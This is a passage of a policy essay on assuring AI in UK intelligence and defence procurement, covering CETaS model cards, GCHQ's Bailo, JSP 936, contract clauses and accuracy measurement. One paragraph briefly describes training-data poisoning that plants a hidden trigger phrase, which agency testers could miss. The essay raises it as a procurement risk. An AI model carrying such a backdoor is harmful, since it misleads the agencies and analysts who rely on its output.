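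The clauses are much weaker on performance. The annex on accuracy contains a single instruction, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law specialist Sanchez-Graells calls the article that relies on it "an empty shell". He argues that inexperienced buyers will accept whatever suppliers propose, and that the few expert buyers could have written their own terms. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy clause but not of the audit clause, which a buyer could use almost as it stands. The blank annex leaves an agency with the same problem as the unsettled risk threshold, because lawyers cannot put a limit into a contract until someone has chosen it.

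A promise about provenance also binds only the company that makes it. The innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on open-source libraries, cloud services and models outside their control, which makes origins hard to trace. The agency's supplier would need similar promises from its own suppliers, but it may have nobody to ask for one when volunteers maintain a free library.

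### Defence contracts in 2026

The CSIS brief proposes more than Powell and Oswald do to keep a system running. A neutral party would hold the training data and model weights, so that the Ministry of Defence could recover them if a supplier failed or refused access. The ministry could also step in to run the service, and suppliers would have to give notice before withdrawing it. Above a set threshold, suppliers would disclose which outside models they used and in which countries the system ran. These terms would fill part of the gap the card leaves on continuity, but a notice period would have been little use when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

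Speed is a harder problem, because completing a full card could take up much of the three months allowed by the route for buying software and AI that the ministry opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Cooke would spread the evidence over the stages of a contract, in proportion to the risk at each stage. Routine retraining would get a quicker check than a change of design or purpose, and the contract would state in advance what should prompt retraining and who decides. This is a more useful reply to the complaint about slow procurement than Powell and Oswald's, which says only that safeguards need balancing with efficiency.

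Amin and Geoghegan reported in *Revealed* (2026) that Palantir, a supplier, led a private review that urged the Ministry of Defence to cut paperwork and relax its scrutiny of new deals. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. It had also given Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, and Amin found in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (2026) that it published neither the contract nor a reason for withholding it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the deal includes audit or provenance terms.

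Contracts also restrict customers. *AI in defence*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a hypothetical tool called Raven Assist that sorts sensor data. Its contract terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. A contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer says a human made the decision, but the supplier says it wrote the ban to keep the tool away from such decisions altogether.

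The firm concludes that suppliers should back important limits with technical controls, such as access permissions and audit logs, because wording alone is unlikely to enforce them. Officials could record the supplier's bans beside the agency's own in part two of a CETaS card. They could also treat each new connection as a reason for review, but only if the contractor told them about it.

### When a supplier will not cooperate

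An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can make disclosure a condition of bidding. It may be unable to add that requirement later because, as Hogan Lovells points out, procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after the award. A customer buying a mass-market product on standard terms has less room to negotiate, and an agency that downloads a free model may have no supplier to negotiate with.

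Powell and Oswald use hypothetical cases to illustrate how the framework can adapt when an agency lacks information about a supplier's model. How well this works depends on which information is missing. The agency can make up for absent performance results by running its own tests, at some expense, but it cannot use tests to find out where the training data came from. If an attacker planted examples in that data to make the model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears, the agency's testers could miss the problem because they would not know which phrase to try. The agency could still use the model for low-stakes work, away from sensitive files, or refuse to use it.

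## What interviews, policy documents and reviews show about cards in use

The UK government and the OECD both list the CETaS card in their catalogues of AI assurance tools, but the listings do not show that anyone has adopted it. Powell and Oswald wrote the UK entry about their own work, and the OECD reprints their text with a disclaimer that it does not vet or endorse the tools. The OECD's page also has a space for users to report their experience, which was empty in November 2025. This is weak evidence that nobody has used the card, since an intelligence agency would be unlikely to describe its checks on a public website.

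CETaS, the card's own research centre, reports no use of it in a later study, which is more telling. Karner and colleagues wrote the study, on AI assurance in defence and security, which CETaS published in January 2026. They cite the 2024 report for its definition of assurance and as earlier research, but they mention no trial of the card, no completed example and no official endorsement. Powell helped to scope and review the study, so Karner and colleagues would probably have heard of any trial that they were free to discuss. An agency may still have tried the card in secret.

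GCHQ's use of model cards does not count as uptake either, because it predates the proposal. Powell and Oswald (2024) say in their policy brief that they built the proposal on the process GCHQ already ran through its Bailo software. Evidence that Bailo works well is therefore only indirect support for the longer card.

The catalogue entry also contains a hint about why uptake might be slow. Powell and Oswald write that the stages "should be straightforward to implement", but they list the need for expertise in several disciplines and "significant organisational capacity" as limitations. For an agency short of reviewers, these limitations probably matter more.

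### How the intelligence agencies use model cards

Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with government and industry representatives between August and October 2025, covering defence and policing as well as national security. Interviews can show how people describe their own organisations and what frustrates them, but not whether a card catches faults. Because of Powell's part in it, the study is not an independent check on the 2024 proposal. The researchers also wanted to know how the UK could enlarge its market for AI assurance.

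One interviewee said that AI assurance in national security was "generally done well" and had developed rapidly over five years. The agencies adopted AI early, when few firms sold assurance, and they had the technical staff to build their own processes. They now use standard sets of questions before deploying a model, along with model cards and ethics panels. One organisation in the intelligence community handles reviews, provenance and audits itself, and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests.

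Each model card in Bailo goes through a technical assessment and a policy assessment. For the screening tool in the earlier examples, the technical reviewer might question the recall figure, and the policy reviewer might ask whether the agency's rules allow the proposed use. An interviewee said that documenting all this was "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated environment.

That remark is the most direct testimony that cards help in British intelligence work. But according to the study's footnotes, the favourable verdict, the description of in-house practice and the praise for documentation all come from a government interview on 7 October 2025. One person may therefore be the source of most of this evidence, and may have been describing their own employer's work.

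Bailo's public documentation describes a further check after the card is complete. Under GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, the model's owner can set a date to recheck the card. Bailo then creates a review and notifies the owner as the date approaches. The owner confirms that the card is still accurate and must enter a date, presumably for the next review.

The model's owner probably knows it best, but also has the most reason to find that nothing needs changing. For this reason, the CETaS card separates the people who fill it in from those who assess it. Its reviews are prompted by events as well as by scheduled dates. By contrast, if a supplier updated a model in June and the owner's next review was due in December, the Bailo card could be wrong for six months unless the owner chose to act early. GCHQ may apply stricter rules to its own staff than the public documentation describes.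 Bailo administrators can upload their own schema, which sets the fields of a card, so GCHQ could probably try the CETaS headings without new software.

The praise for in-house assurance is hard to reconcile with what Powell and Oswald heard in 2023, when interviewees complained that buyers were ignorant and that data had unknown origins. Two more years of practice may explain some of the difference. Karner and colleagues do not say whether the favourable account covers models the agencies bought or only those they built, so the two groups may also have had different systems in mind. An agency can easily document training data it chose itself, but the same staff might have to leave that part of the form blank for a supplier's model.

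Some later interviews support this reading. People in defence and security told Karner and colleagues that outside products needed more risk management than in-house ones, partly because of supply chains and the provenance of data. One interviewee objected to any assurance process that took place wholly "outside of Crown control".

### Buyers who do not know what to request

The study found that government buyers in defence, national security and policing struggle to say what assurance they need. Senior officials and procurement specialists may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier to produce. Some people assume that any system the government buys has already been assured, so they would have no reason to ask for evidence.

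A standard form would help with this, because buyers could send it to suppliers without having to devise the list of entries themselves. Karner and colleagues recommend something similar, "simplified worksheets" that set out the evidence a supplier must provide. Much of the CETaS card already does this, though, oddly, they do not mention it. Their finding supports using some kind of form, but the word "simplified" suggests that a six-part card may be more than many buyers can manage.

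An industry interviewee said that if every kind of AI has to meet the same criteria, the criteria may miss some risks and needlessly restrict fairly harmless uses. The same problem would affect a worksheet. A tool that suggests meeting times, for example, doesn't need an analysis of how an enemy might deceive it. Powell and Oswald would let agencies ask for less evidence in such cases, but someone has to decide which cases qualify, and interviewees said that parts of the sector had not mapped their levels of risk well enough to do so.

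The study also found that organisations often did not know how others in government were assuring their AI. A police force or military unit could therefore spend months writing a form that an intelligence agency already had. GCHQ has published Bailo's code, which helps, but the code does not include the agency's completed cards or its reviewers' judgement.

### Defence's rules for suppliers' AI

Interviewees were less complimentary about defence. They saw "pockets of excellence" in its testing and legal review of technology generally, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". The Ministry of Defence is much larger than the agencies, which tends to fragment its governance. It also lacks technical staff and secure computing. One interviewee said colleagues regarded assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery.

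The Ministry of Defence's rules are easier to examine than its practice. Its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to ministry staff but not to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, but it does not show whether staff comply. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

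The directive's central rule on suppliers is that teams must have the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI that the ministry develops itself. The directive says this can be harder to achieve than with ordinary software, and that teams may have to build extra assurance capacity to make up for missing evidence. The rule is compatible with the interviewees' view that outside products need more work, because a team that starts with less information has to do more to reach the same standard.

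The directive is stricter than the CETaS card about the origins of data. It requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test a system, including third-party data. The card lets an agency record a gap and decide whether to accept the risk. Read literally, the directive would rule out Fable 5, because Anthropic did not disclose its training data.

The directive does not, however, cover common office tools where the risk from their output is low. It also allows "tailoring" when a team cannot comply with a requirement, provided the team assesses and manages the additional risk. An official with a useful model and an uncooperative supplier could therefore make the same decision as under the CETaS card, but would have to justify departing from a rule.

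JSP 936 also requires some of the argument that most of the CETaS template leaves out. A supplier that uses third-party software, including open-source tools and libraries, must develop "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the finished AI. A supplier that built the screening tool with a free language-processing library would have to explain why an analyst could still rely on the results, not just name the library.

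The ministry's paragraph on export controls covers some of what the card leaves out. The ministry recommends that teams assess foreign restrictions on data, algorithms and models, so that it remains free to operate, maintain and upgrade its AI. It published this advice 19 months before a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The advice is not mandatory, however, and assessing a restriction does not provide a replacement model.

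### From model cards to system cards

JSP 936 requires relevant information to accompany every model that the ministry develops for real use. This should include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses, and the conditions its makers designed it for. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they can get this information. These rules describe the purpose of a model card, and the cover note lists a template model card among the preliminary tools available inside the ministry, which also include question sets for assurance and a framework for managing ethical risk.

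Suppliers could not see all of this material. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory Dstl, states that the directive's ethical risk toolkit was not public in July 2025. It advises readers to ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl. A company with a contract can do that, but a start-up deciding whether to bid may have no contact at either.

According to Whittaker, the Defence AI Centre's 2026 AI Practitioner's Handbook adds data cards and system cards to model cards because a model card alone does not give enough information about the setting or the wider risks. The system card is meant to be a "single source of truth" on the risks of the whole system and its environment.

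Powell and Oswald preferred a system card to a model card for much the same reason, but the resemblance does not show that they influenced the ministry. Whittaker does not connect the handbook with their report, and technology companies were publishing system cards before either document existed. The CETaS card covers data, law, ethics and performance in one document, while the handbook has separate cards for models, data and systems. One model card can therefore be reused for several systems, but a reviewer has to read several cards together to judge any one system. Whittaker does not list the fields of the handbook's system card, so it is unclear how far its contents overlap with those of the CETaS card.

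After JSP 936 appeared, each of the Ministry of Defence's component organisations also nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that their organisations have suitable processes and a way to refer problems upwards. In its summary of the report, the ministry calls this "the start of a journey". The appointments give defence something like the accountable senior managers whom Powell and Oswald wanted, but nominating an officer does not guarantee better reviews.

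A newer scheme could give those officers better evidence. The Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena, where suppliers compete to test and demonstrate their models on defence tasks, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. If competitors face the same tasks, officials can compare their results more fairly than they could using each company's own tests. Karner and colleagues warn that AI is hard to test this way once it is part of a larger platform. Results from the Arena would therefore be more useful for a model card than for a system card.

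### How much evidence is enough

In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the difficulties in applying JSP 936. They worked through the directive's requirements and identified eight problem areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, ethics and how people work with AI. They concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills, according to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. A review of this kind can find gaps in the rules but cannot show how often project teams get stuck on them.

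Some interviewees told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 was useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions with the ministry and the Army, but that they needed more detail. Other researchers reached the same conclusion by reading the rules. Together, the two findings are fairly good evidence that defence needs more specific guidance. They are much weaker evidence about the intelligence agencies, which JSP 936 does not cover.

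The directive's vagueness is partly deliberate. It contains no scale of dependability and leaves the owners of each risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The ministry argues that AI is too varied for it to prescribe how teams should handle the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. A route planner and a language model for personnel work do need different tests, which is a reason not to set a single threshold for everything, but the ministry could still set one for each common type of use. An interviewee in the 2026 study favoured such an arrangement, in which government would set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers would produce evidence that they met them, and government would then validate the system.

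The directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", and CSIS observes that this duty has yet to become concrete. A supplier needs a more specific requirement, such as a weekly test on 500 fresh messages, before it can price the work.

JSP 936 offers one way to decide what is good enough. Where AI replaces older technology or human judgement, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. If analysts reading the 10,000 messages by hand found 80 of the 100 important ones, the screening tool would pass, because it finds 90 at its low threshold. But someone would first have to measure how well the analysts do, and organisations rarely have that figure. The comparison also covers only missed messages, not how many irrelevant private ones people would open under each method.

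A reported score also depends on the tester's choices. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, examines what 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance require, including how organisations should check outputs and who sets the standards. It begins with an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The researchers compared eight configurations, checked the answers against labels that people had chosen, and repeated one test five times without changing anything.

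Leaving out the questions whose correct topic was in dispute raised the reported accuracy. The method of extracting a score from the model's output also changed the share of answers flagged for a person to check. Neither choice would be obvious from a single figure on a card, yet the scoring method would affect how many staff an agency needed.

Leaving out hard cases can greatly raise a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose a supplier tests a document sorter on 1,000 reports, and experts disagree about how to categorise 200 of them. The tool matches the official label on 760 of the 800 clear reports and on 100 of the disputed ones, so its accuracy is 95% on the clear reports and 86% overall. If a contract required 90%, the supplier could pass or fail depending on which reports it counted. The supplier could explain why it chose accuracy as a measure, as the CETaS card requires, and still not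 mention the disputed reports. A useful threshold must therefore specify the test cases as well as the score. In intelligence work, the disputed cases may be the ones that analysts most need help with.
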